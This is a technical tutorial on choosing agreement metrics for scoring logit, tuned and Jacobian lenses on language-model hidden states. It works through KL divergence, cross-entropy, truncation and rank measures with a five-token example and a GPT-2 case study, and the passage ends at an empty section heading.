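# Choosing agreement metrics for scoring layerwise decoders of language models

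## What a layerwise decoder is and what it can be scored against

A layerwise decoder, or lens, is a function that turns the internal state of a language model at an intermediate layer into a probability distribution over the next token. Interpretability researchers use lenses to examine a prediction while the model is still forming it. Different kinds of lens often give different distributions for the same layer, so researchers score each lens by how well its distribution agrees with a reference, most often the model's final output. The metrics in use do not all rank the lenses in the same order, so the choice of metric can determine which lens looks best.

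### From text to a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in and put out. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in the first lens experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some recent models have more than 250,000. A single word may need several tokens. For example, "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

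The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. The vector at a given layer and position is the hidden state, written h_ℓ for layer ℓ. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes an update and adds it on:

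h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here F_ℓ is what layer ℓ computes. The hidden state is a running sum that every layer adds to, so researchers call the sequence of hidden states at one position the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector, which keeps its numbers in a standard range, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives one number per token, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token, but logits can be negative and do not add up to one. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the final distribution, p. The model computes one such distribution at every position in a text,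 so a passage of a thousand tokens gives a thousand distributions to compare a lens with.

### Three lenses

Nothing prevents a researcher from taking the last step early. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did so with GPT-2, applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of the middle layers. This is the logit lens, and its distribution q at layer ℓ is

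q = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens sets the sum of the updates from later layers to zero. The final state equals h_ℓ plus that sum, so the lens gives the output the model would have produced had it stopped at layer ℓ.

Whether that output is meaningful depends on the format of the middle layers. The unembedding matrix W_U fits the final state, but an earlier state might hold the same information in a different arrangement. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and W_U reads the token "tea" off the first and "coffee" off the second. A model about to answer "tea" ends with the state (3, 0). If the middle layers keep the two numbers in the opposite order and a late layer swaps them back, the middle state is (0, 3). The logit lens then returns "coffee", even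 though the middle state contains everything the model needs for "tea".

The original post raised the same worry: a model could rotate its vectors at each layer without losing information, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense. It also gave two reasons why GPT-2 apparently doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the running sum, so keeping the same format is easy to learn. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies don't guarantee that the format stays the same. Belrose and colleagues compared the statistics of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B and found that they differ more the farther apart the layers are, often with a sharp change at the very end.

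Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned correction in front of the unembedding:

q = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Such a map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, is called an affine map. Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ, which the researchers fit so that q is as close as possible to p. In the invented case, A_ℓ would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and the lens would return "tea". The lens reuses the model's own unembedding, which keeps the lens fairly small. For a model with the dimensions of the largest GPT-2, each A_ℓ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would need about 80 million per layer.

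The Jacobian lens also multiplies the state by a matrix first, but nobody fits that matrix to the output. It comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ask how much each number in the final state would move if one nudged each number in the intermediate state a little. A table of such sensitivities is a Jacobian. It differs from one context to the next, so they average it over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each:

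J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

q = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the tea-and-coffee model this Jacobian is again the swap matrix, so the lens gets "tea" right without being trained. All three lenses apply an optional map to the state and then the model's own unembedding. If the map leaves the state unchanged, both newer lenses are the same as the logit lens.

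The Jacobian lens averages over t′ ≥ t, that is, over the current position and every later one, so a state that has little effect on the next token but a substantial effect on a token ten places later will still show up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, therefore interpret the readout as an expectation over future outputs, though one made up mostly of short-range predictions. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognize dangerous requests, warns against treating its distribution as a next-token prediction at all. The lens can still be scored against p, but this tests it on next-token prediction, which its construction does not single out.

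The other detail is where the Jacobian ends. The formula runs to the final layer, but Gurnee and colleagues stop at the penultimate layer by default on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they mainly studied. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readout, and they suggest this may be because that layer specializes in calibrating next-token probabilities. If they are right, the default omits the step that sets the numbers in p. An older variant of the logit lens runs the intermediate state through the last layer before decoding it. Two lenses with the same name can therefore differ in whether they include that layer, and a fair comparison has to keep this choice the same.

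*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian describes a function accurately only near the point where it is computed. The lens uses J_ℓ, an average over many points, for every state. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee a good approximation of what the later layers do with a particular state, which is another reason to score the lens.

### The reference

Scoring a lens requires choosing a reference to compare it with, a metric for the comparison, and a way to summarize thousands of comparisons as a number or a curve. Papers tend to discuss the metric and skip the other two choices, although the reference probably matters most.

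The final distribution is the natural candidate. It takes no extra computation to obtain, exists at every position of every text, and needs no human labels. It is also where the residual stream ends up. If each layer refines a guess about the next token, as Belrose and colleagues view the model, then a good lens should show that guess approaching p. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies this reasoning to a protein model, measuring how far each layer is from the model's final prediction.

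But an intermediate layer might not hold the output yet, because later layers can still change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues describe a novice who gave a model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and looked at it through the logit lens. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". If "steward" really was the leading candidate at one of those layers, a lens that reports it there is correct. Yet any measure of top-token agreement with the final output would score that lens the same as one that returned gibberish, and would give a perfect score to a lens that already reported "co".

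The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. The logit lens and the tuned lens mainly estimate what the model is likely to predict, while the Jacobian lens is meant to show what the model is computing along the way. On that account, agreement with p is a fair test of the logit and tuned lenses but a doubtful test of the Jacobian lens, and Gurnee and colleagues indeed do not count low agreement as a fault in their lens.

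A lens can also be scored against the actual text, by how much probability it gives to the token that comes next. If a model wrongly completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", a lens that predicts "Sydney" is faithful to the model but scores poorly against text that continues with "Canberra". In principle, a lens with trained parameters might instead score well against the text by learning facts about language that the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues give this as a reason for training their lens on the model's output and not on the text, though they report scores against both.

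When researchers write the program that generates the text, they know the exact probability of every possible next token. Scoring a layer against this source distribution shows how close it comes to the best possible prediction, but this is only possible for artificial data.

The last kind of reference is an intermediate concept that the model must use to reach the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts for which they knew such a concept in advance. On one prompt, the model answers "red" by way of "Mars", and a lens succeeds if it shows "Mars", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. This comes closest to what many people want a lens for. But it is also the most laborious reference to build, it covers only steps that the researchers thought of beforehand, and it works poorly for concepts that take several tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of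 "photoperiodism". If a lens shows only "photo", nobody can tell which word the model was representing.

### The comparison and the summary

Four kinds of measure are usual. Forward and reverse KL divergence and output cross-entropy compare whole distributions. Text cross-entropy and perplexity use the probability of the token that follows in the text. Top-1 agreement, top-k inclusion and top-k overlap check whether the most probable tokens coincide. The fourth kind is the rank of the final layer's top token in the lens's ordering of the vocabulary.

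The choice of reference limits which measures can be used. The final distribution allows all of them except the two that need a text. A text supplies one token per position and a known concept supplies one word, so the lens can be scored only by the probability or rank it gives that token. *Silent Alarm*, for example, uses only the 100 most probable tokens at each layer.

The next step is to summarise the readings, and choices made here can easily go unnoticed. Belrose and colleagues average over a random sample of 16.4 million tokens. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise, uses only the last token of the prompt. It checks whether a given entity is among the lens's top 100 tokens, subtracts the same figure for a control entity, and averages over a band of layers fixed in advance. Gurnee and colleagues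 instead count a concept as found if it enters the top k at any layer. A concept that appears at one layer out of ten scores 1 under the any-layer rule and 0.1 under the average, before any subtraction, so the any-layer rule is more favourable to a lens that shows concepts only briefly.

### Comparing lenses and tracing layers

Researchers use scores in two ways. One is to compare several lenses at the same layer. The lenses all receive the same hidden state, so any difference between their scores comes from the lenses. These comparisons should leave out the last layer, as *Silent Dissent* does, because the logit and Jacobian lenses both return the model's output there.

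The other use is to follow one lens up through the layers and interpret the curve as the growth of the prediction. This curve is harder to interpret because the hidden state changes along with the score. In the tea-and-coffee model, the logit lens disagrees with the output at every middle layer and agrees at the end. The curve would suggest that the model reached its answer late, although only the format changed late. A tuned lens removes this error because each layer gets its own map. However, Barez and colleagues caution that maps fitted to the final output may hide intermediate steps and return something close to the eventual answer too early. A curve that rises late under the logit lens and early under the tuned lens is therefore compatible with a model that reached its answer at any layer in between.

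## Three invented lenses on a five-token vocabulary

With a vocabulary of five tokens, the reader can work out every score by hand. Suppose a model has read "She poured herself a cup of" and gives the final distribution p in the table below. Three invented lenses decode an intermediate layer at the same position.

| Token | Model, p | Flat lens | Swapped lens | Peaked lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
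| tea | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| water | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| milk | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| soup | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The flat and peaked lenses both rank all five tokens correctly, but the flat lens spreads its probability too evenly and the peaked lens gives "tea" far too much. The swapped lens matches the model exactly on three tokens but puts "coffee" narrowly ahead of "tea".

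### The scores

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is an average of log-ratios. The log-ratio for a token is the logarithm of one distribution's probability divided by the other's, so it is zero where the two agree. An average needs weights, and these can come from either distribution, which gives two versions:

forward KL = KL(p || q) = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v)

reverse KL = KL(q || p) = Σ_v q_v log(q_v / p_v)

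The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both versions are zero if the lens matches the model exactly and positive otherwise, though individual terms in the sum can be negative.

Output cross-entropy uses the model's probabilities as weights too, but averages only the lens's side of the ratio:

output cross-entropy = −Σ_v p_v log q_v

Total variation uses differences instead of ratios:

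total variation = ½ Σ_v |p_v − q_v|

Total variation equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the lens give to any set of tokens. For the flat lens, that set is "tea" and "coffee", which have a combined probability of 0.80 under the model and 0.55 under the lens, so the total variation is 0.25. *Comparing prediction trajectories*, a tutorial for the Tuned Lens software library, plots forward KL and cross-entropy layer by layer and uses total variation to compare the trajectories of two prompts.

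The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

Jensen–Shannon = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m)

It is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats.

The last two scores use only the order of the tokens. At a single position, top-1 agreement is either yes or no, and the rank of the final top token is where "tea" falls in the lens's ordering.

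| Score | Flat lens | Swapped lens | Peaked lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.254 |
| Reverse KL | 0.287 | 0.037 | 0.203 |
| Output cross-entropy | 1.358 | 1.203 | 1.421 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0539 | 0.0091 | 0.0546 |
| Top-1 agreement | yes | no | yes |
| Rank of "tea" | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The swapped lens is the best of the three by a wide margin on every score that uses the whole distribution, but it is the only one that fails on top-1 agreement. Forward KL is lower for the flat lens than for the peaked one, and reverse KL gives the opposite order.

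Jensen–Shannon divergence scores those two almost equally because it sits between forward and reverse KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) describes a family of divergences in which the midpoint m becomes a weighted mixture of the two distributions. After rescaling, the family has forward KL at one end and reverse KL at the other, and the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence is the case with equal weights.

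### How each token counts

The next table splits both KL directions into their terms. Rounding makes the last column miss its total by 0.001.

| Token | Flat, forward | Flat, reverse | Swapped, forward | Swapped, reverse | Peaked, forward | Peaked, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.255 | −0.153 | 0.137 | −0.104 | −0.235 | 0.376 |
| coffee | 0.055 | −0.046 | −0.101 | 0.141 | 0.208 | −0.104 |
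| water | −0.043 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 | −0.053 |
| milk | −0.053 | 0.198 | 0 | 0 | 0.060 | −0.013 |
| soup | −0.023 | 0.230 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | −0.002 |
| Total | 0.191 | 0.287 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.254 | 0.203 |

The flat lens gives "soup" a probability of 0.10, ten times the model's 0.01 and the largest ratio in that column. Forward KL multiplies the log of the model-to-lens ratio by the model's 0.01, giving a term of only −0.023. Reverse KL multiplies the log of the lens-to-model ratio by the lens's 0.10, giving 0.230, the largest of the five terms. A negative term doesn't mean that the lens matches the model well on that token, since only the total is a score. The flat lens's excess on "milk" and "soup" still raises its forward KL, because probabilities add up to one and the excess was taken mostly from "tea", where the positive term appears.

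The peaked lens shows the opposite pattern. It gives "coffee" half the probability it should have and "water" about a quarter of what it should, and these two tokens account for most of its forward KL. Its reverse KL comes entirely from "tea".

Forward KL is therefore high when a lens gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under the model, and reverse KL is high when a lens gives substantial probability to tokens that are unlikely under the model. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the two directions in the same way for distillation, where most of the work on them happens. In distillation, researchers train a small "student" model to copy the distributions of a larger "teacher", so the student corresponds to the lens and the teacher to the model. That literature calls forward KL "mode-covering" because the student has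 to cover everything that is likely under the teacher, and reverse KL "mode-seeking" because the student can concentrate on one of the teacher's likely outputs and leave out the rest.

The direction matters little for a lens that is close to the output. The swapped lens scores 0.036 in one direction and 0.037 in the other. Zucchet and Linderman show that, in general, the two directions have the same shape near an exact match and differ only when the distributions are substantially different. Most lenses approach the output at late layers, so comparisons there will usually give the same result in both directions. At early layers, the choice of direction can determine which lens scores better.

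Total variation sums half the absolute difference between each token's two probabilities, regardless of how likely the token is. A change from 0.50 to 0.45 therefore counts the same as a change from 0.05 to 0. This makes the metric easy to interpret, but it also limits the penalty for dropping a token altogether to that token's own probability.

### How the scores respond to the logits

It also helps to know how each score changes when one of the lens's logits moves. Write z_k for the lens's logit on token k. Raising z_k raises q_k and lowers every other probability:

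∂q_v / ∂z_k = q_v (1[v = k] − q_k)

Here 1[v = k] is 1 for the token itself and 0 for the others. Applying this to the two sums gives

∂ forward KL / ∂z_k = q_k − p_k

∂ reverse KL / ∂z_k = q_k [log(q_k / p_k) − reverse KL]

A positive value means that raising the logit makes the score worse.

| Token | Flat, forward | Flat, reverse | Peaked, forward | Peaked, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | −0.200 | −0.239 | 0.300 | 0.213 |
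| coffee | −0.050 | −0.117 | −0.150 | −0.134 |
| water | 0.050 | 0.000 | −0.110 | −0.061 |
| milk | 0.110 | 0.155 | −0.031 | −0.015 |
| soup | 0.090 | 0.202 | −0.009 | −0.003 |

The forward gradient is the lens's error in probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The reverse gradient is almost exactly zero at "water" under the flat lens, even though the lens gives this token 0.20 and the model gives it 0.15. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), another distillation paper, shows that lowering an overestimated token's logit improves reverse KL only if the token's log-ratio exceeds the reverse KL of the whole distribution. The log-ratio of "water" is 0.288, and the flat lens's reverse KL is 0.287. Any token that the lens overestimates with a log-ratio below 0.287 would have a gradient of the wrong sign, because the lens overestimates other tokens more and shifting probability from them to this one still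 reduces reverse KL.

*ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the two directions as complementary because forward KL pushes harder on tokens that the student underestimates, while reverse KL pulls harder on tokens that it overestimates. The paper differentiates with respect to each probability while holding the others fixed. The rule is less reliable for gradients with respect to logits. The flat lens underestimates "tea", yet its reverse gradient there (−0.239) is larger in magnitude than its forward gradient. The peaked lens overestimates "tea", yet its forward gradient there (0.300) is larger than its reverse gradient. The rule does hold once a probability is very small, which is the case that matters most.

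### When a probability approaches zero

A fourth lens copies the model but moves nearly all of the probability of "water" to "tea", so that "water" has a small probability ε and "tea" has 0.65 − ε.

| ε | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Forward gradient on "water" | Reverse gradient on "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.621 | 0.164 | 0.149 | −0.149 | −0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 1.657 | 0.171 | 0.150 | −0.150 | −0.00001 |
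| 0.000000001 | 2.693 | 0.171 | 0.150 | −0.150 | −0.00000002 |

Forward KL grows without limit as ε shrinks, by about 1.04 nats for every thousandfold cut. Reverse KL levels off at 0.171, below the scores of both the flat and the peaked lens. A lens that assigns almost no probability to a word that the model gives 15% would therefore rank second of the four by reverse KL and last by forward KL.

When a lens is trained with forward KL, the gradient on "water" stays at its full size of 0.15 however small ε becomes. With reverse KL, the gradient approaches zero as ε shrinks, because it is multiplied by the lens's own probability for the token. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives this limit and notes that it concerns how fast a student learns the token, while the best possible student is the same in both directions. Speed can still matter a good deal in practice. When Piskorz and colleagues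 trained small Llama models for a fixed 150 steps, average accuracy across all their settings ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

Reverse KL grows without limit as the model's probability for a token goes to zero while the lens's does not. Suppose the model's probability for "soup" drops to one in a million, and the probability it loses goes to "tea". The flat lens still gives "soup" 0.10, so its reverse KL rises from 0.287 to 1.202, while its forward KL rises from 0.191 to 0.229. At any position, a real model gives tiny probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so a lens that spreads even a modest share of its probability over them will probably have a high reverse KL.

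In exact arithmetic a softmax never returns zero, so both directions stay finite, but 16-bit arithmetic rounds very small probabilities to zero. A researcher can avoid an infinite score by smoothing, for example by mixing a small uniform share λ into the lens's distribution, but the score then depends on λ. If the fourth lens gives "water" exactly zero, smoothing with λ = 1% yields a forward KL of 0.518, and λ = 0.01% yields 1.207. Scores from papers that use different values of λ therefore aren't comparable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a kind of smoothing with a fixed constant. Its midpoint m is at least half of p everywhere, so no log-ratio can exceed log 2, and the fourth lens scores 0.057, barely worse than the flat lens at 0.054.

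Rounding also causes errors when two distributions nearly match. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) measures the divergence between a Qwen2.5 model and quantized versions of it, which store their weights with fewer bits. With PyTorch's standard function in 16-bit arithmetic, the average KL came out below zero for 24 of 28 layers, which is impossible for a true KL, and 19 of the 378 pairs of layers came out in the wrong order. Comparing lenses at the last few layers also depends on small differences between small numbers, so it is safest to compute the log-probabilities from the logits in at least 32-bit precision.

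### Truncating to the top tokens

Many researchers don't sum over the whole vocabulary. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) reports that distillation researchers typically keep only the teacher's 10 to 128 most probable tokens, out of vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000, and disagree about whether this loses anything. It cites a result showing that truncation can drop tokens critical for using a tool while keeping 99.99% of the probability.

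The treatment of the discarded probability can matter more than the number of tokens kept. Suppose a researcher keeps only the model's top two tokens, "tea" and "coffee". There are then at least three ways to calculate forward KL. The researcher can renormalize both distributions over the two tokens, renormalize only the model's, or combine all the other tokens into a single extra token, the tail bucket.

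| Forward KL from the top two tokens | Flat lens | Swapped lens | Peaked lens | Exact copy of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.254 | 0 |
| Both renormalized | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.138 | 0 |
| Only the model renormalized | 0.611 | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.223 |
| Tail bucket | 0.148 | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0 |

Each treatment has a different winner. Renormalizing both favours the flat lens, because its ratio of "tea" to "coffee" is reasonable and its excess on the other tokens drops out of the calculation. If one renormalizes only the model, the peaked lens wins, and it even beats a perfect copy. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) contains the formula that explains this. With a target confined to a set S of top tokens, forward KL splits into two parts:

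−log q(S) + KL within S

The first part rewards a lens for putting probability on S, regardless of how much the model puts there. This can be useful when training a student, but it biases a measure of agreement towards overconfident lenses.

In this example, the tail bucket keeps the original order of the lenses. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the chain rule that splits forward KL over the whole vocabulary into terms for the total probability on the top tokens, the relative probabilities of those tokens, and the distribution within the tail. For the flat lens, these terms are 0.138, 0.010 and 0.043, which add up to 0.191. The bucket drops only the last term, which can't be negative, so the result is never higher than the full forward KL. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proves that merging tokens never raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence either. A bucket can still change the order of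 two lenses if most of their difference lies inside the tail.

Reverse KL has the same problem, and truncating it can also produce a negative score. If the sum stops after the top two tokens, the flat lens gets −0.199, which appears better than the 0 a perfect lens would get. *ResOPD* (2026) compares three ways of truncating reverse KL in training and finds that none gives the gradient of the full version in general. Scores that count how many top tokens two distributions share also need a choice of k, but they don't need a rule for the tail.

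### Cross-entropy gives the same order as forward KL

The score table has output cross-entropy and forward KL in the same order, and this is true of any set of lenses. Splitting the logarithm in forward KL gives

forward KL = Σ_v p_v log p_v − Σ_v p_v log q_v

The second part, with its minus sign, is output cross-entropy. The first is minus the entropy of p, written H(p), which measures how spread out the model's distribution is. Therefore

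output cross-entropy = H(p) + forward KL

In the example, H(p) is 1.167 nats, and adding it to 0.191, 0.036 and 0.254 gives the cross-entropies in the table. H(p) doesn't depend on the lens. When scores are averaged over many positions, the average entropy adds the same amount to every lens's score, so the order of the lenses and the differences between their scores stay the same.

The ratio between two lenses' scores does depend on the metric. The flat lens has more than five times the forward KL of the swapped lens but only 13% more cross-entropy, so a percentage improvement in one metric cannot be used to estimate the percentage improvement in the other. Also, an exact copy of the model has a cross-entropy of H(p), not zero.

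The identity preserves the order only if every lens is scored on the same positions. Suppose one lens has a forward KL of 0.1 on text where the model's entropy averages 2.0, and another has 0.5 on text where it averages 1.0. Their cross-entropies are 2.1 and 1.5, so the lens with the higher KL appears better. Text cross-entropy has no such identity with forward KL, so it can order lenses differently.

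It also matters which distribution supplies the weights. Zucchet and Linderman write reverse KL as a cross-entropy with the lens's weights minus the entropy of the lens:

reverse KL = −Σ_v q_v log p_v − H(q)

Here the entropy differs between lenses, so we cannot leave it out. The cross-entropy alone is 1.832 for the flat lens, 1.228 for the swapped lens and 0.845 for the peaked lens, while an exact copy of the model would get 1.167. A researcher who computed cross-entropy with the arguments in the wrong order would rank the peaked lens above an exact copy, and would give the best score to a lens that always puts all its probability on the model's top token.

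### Ranks ignore the scale of the logits

Doubling every logit of the flat lens is the same as squaring each probability and dividing by the new total, because e^(2z) is the square of e^z. The lens's probabilities become (0.400, 0.278, 0.178, 0.100, 0.044), and its forward KL falls from 0.191 to 0.058. Top-1 agreement, the rank of "tea", and all rank correlations over the vocabulary stay the same, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number never reorders them.

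| Lens and multiplier | Forward KL | Rank of "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, × 1 | 0.191 | 1 |
| Flat, × 2 | 0.058 | 1 |
| Flat, × 3 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Peaked, × 1 | 0.254 | 1 |
| Peaked, × ½ | 0.019 | 1 |
| Swapped, × 1 | 0.036 | 2 |

Tripling the flat lens's logits brings its forward KL below that of the swapped lens, as does halving the peaked lens's logits. Nearly all of the divergence of these two lenses came from the scale of their logits. Rescaling barely helps the swapped lens, because its divergence comes from the order of its tokens. Even the best multiplier leaves its forward KL at 0.036, since no positive multiplier can rank "tea" first again.

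One can find out which way the scale is off without trying any multipliers. Write s for the multiplier. The rate at which forward KL changes with s, starting from s = 1, follows from the logit gradient above:

d forward KL / ds = Σ_v (q_v − p_v) z_v = output cross-entropy − H(q)

For the flat lens, cross-entropy minus entropy is 1.358 − 1.544 = −0.186, so larger logits would reduce the cross-entropy. For the peaked lens, the difference is 1.421 − 0.641 = 0.780, so smaller logits would reduce it. At the best scale, the cross-entropy and entropy are equal. Zucchet and Linderman similarly prove that when a student with the usual output layer is at an optimum of forward KL, its average entropy equals its average cross-entropy with the teacher. Checking this for a lens takes little extra computation, because anyone who has computed the cross-entropy already has the lens's probabilities.

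Whether a wrong scale should count against a lens depends on how the lens is used. If a researcher wants to report that the model was 50% sure of "tea" by layer 20, the flat lens's 0.30 is an error. If the aim is to list candidate words, the scale is irrelevant, and scoring by forward KL would mean rejecting a lens that lists them correctly. Scoring by rank carries the opposite risk, since a lens can rank tokens correctly with almost no information about their probabilities. As the flat lens's logits shrink towards zero, its forward KL approaches 0.442, the score of a lens that gives every token 0.20, but "tea" stays in first place.

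### When a low KL guarantees the same top token

The swapped lens has the lowest KL in both directions but still gets the top token wrong. A lens with low enough KL must get the top token right, and how low depends on d, the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, here 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

Let i be the model's top token, and suppose the lens puts some other token j first. Then q_j is at least q_i, while p_i exceeds p_j by at least d. Adding up the lens's errors on these two tokens gives

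(p_i − q_i) + (q_j − p_j) = (p_i − p_j) + (q_j − q_i) ≥ d

So the sum V of the absolute differences between p and q over the vocabulary is at least d. By Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least V²/2. A lens with a different top token therefore has a KL of at least d²/2, so a KL below d²/2 guarantees that the top tokens agree. Swapping p and q doesn't change V, so the guarantee applies to both forward and reverse KL. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) warns that some authors define V with an extra factor of one half. That version is the total variation used here, and with it the inequality becomes KL ≥ 2 × (total variation)².

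In the example the threshold is 0.20²/2 = 0.020 nats. The swapped lens, at 0.036, is above it. The bound is somewhat cautious. The lowest forward KL at which "coffee" can draw level with "tea" belongs to a lens that gives both of them 0.40 and copies the rest, and it is 0.0253. For reverse KL, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, derive a sharper threshold from the two highest probabilities. They wanted to know how far an image classifier's output can shift before its top class changes. Their result covers a broader family of divergences, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) writes out the KL case:

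−log(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, and the value in the example is 0.0257. The simple bound is lower mainly because it does not account for the top two tokens having only 0.80 of the model's probability.

The guarantee applies to individual positions, but papers report averages. If the average forward KL is 0.005 and the gap is at least 0.20 everywhere, then at most a quarter of the positions can have different top tokens, since each of those has a KL of at least 0.020. Real models also have many positions where the top two tokens are nearly tied. With a gap of 0.002, the threshold is two millionths of a nat, which is too small to be useful in practice. At such positions a lens can be almost perfect and still pick a different top token, so it makes sense to report top-1 agreement separately for positions where the gap is large.

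Evidence on how closely the two measures follow each other comes from model compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares quantized and pruned models with their originals and finds that KL divergence correlates well with the share of changed answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reviews later work, including a finding that KL tracks how much two models disagree but not in which direction. The correlation may well be weaker for lenses, because a compressed model usually stays close to its original, while an early-layer lens may be far from the model's output.

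Agreement on the top token doesn't limit KL. The fourth lens, which gives "water" very little probability, has "tea" on top in every row of its table, yet its forward KL passes 2.6 nats and keeps growing as ε shrinks. Reverse KL behaves the same way when the model's own probabilities become small, as with the one-in-a-million "soup" and the flat lens. Total variation uses all of the probabilities, but it doesn't put an upper limit on KL either. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) explains that no such limit exists in general, and that the one available for a finite set of outcomes depends on the smallest probability in the second distribution. For forward KL, that is the probability of the lens's least likely token, which in a vocabulary of 50,000 can be so small that the limit is useless.

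## The logit lens on GPT-2: top token, rank and KL from the same activations

*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, is a good first case because it applies three scores to the same hidden states. The model is the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, and the main text is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Each plot is a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, so it shows every position separately instead of an average. The lens, model and text stay the same, so any difference between the plots comes from the score.

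### Three views of the same layers

The first grid prints the lens's top guess in each cell and outlines the cells that match the final top guess. Guesses from earlier layers are mostly wrong, though often sensible. After "GPT-3, an aut", one layer's top guess is "oreceptor", and the final guess is the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an earlier guess is "million", and the final guess is a comma. The abstract continues with "billion", so "million" is arguably closer to the text than the comma, but top-1 agreement with the final output counts it as a miss.

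When a layer's top guess differs from the model's final one, the top guess alone also doesn't show whether the final token ranks second or 40,000th at that layer. The second grid therefore shows the rank of the final top token. In most cases this token already ranks high by the middle layers, though the top guess there is often still a different token. Nostalgebraist concludes that the candidates are roughly right by then, even if their order and probabilities are off.

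Rank, however, follows only one token and ignores how probable it is. The third grid shows forward KL, KL(final || layer), which uses the whole distribution. It falls more smoothly from layer to layer than you would expect from the top guesses. Some of this smoothness comes from the score itself. Suppose four successive layers give "tea" probabilities of 0.30, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.48 in the five-token example, while "coffee" falls from 0.50 to 0.44, 0.38 and 0.32 and the other tokens match the model. Forward KL falls gradually, from 0.102 to 0.049, 0.016 and 0.001. Top-1 agreement switches from no to yes between the second and third layers because "tea" overtakes "coffee", although the two probabilities change by the same amount at every step.

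The correct answer's rank doesn't always improve much before it becomes the top guess. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text whose first two sentences both contain the phrase "when people say plasma". After the second "people say", the model correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks poorly until the very last layers, where it becomes the top guess. This is surprising because the model only has to repeat a phrase that appears word for word in its input. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that the model stores "plasma" in some other form and retrieves it at the end. But the plots would look the same if the model retrieved the word earlier in a format the unembedding matrix can't decode.

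### Does the input vanish after one layer?

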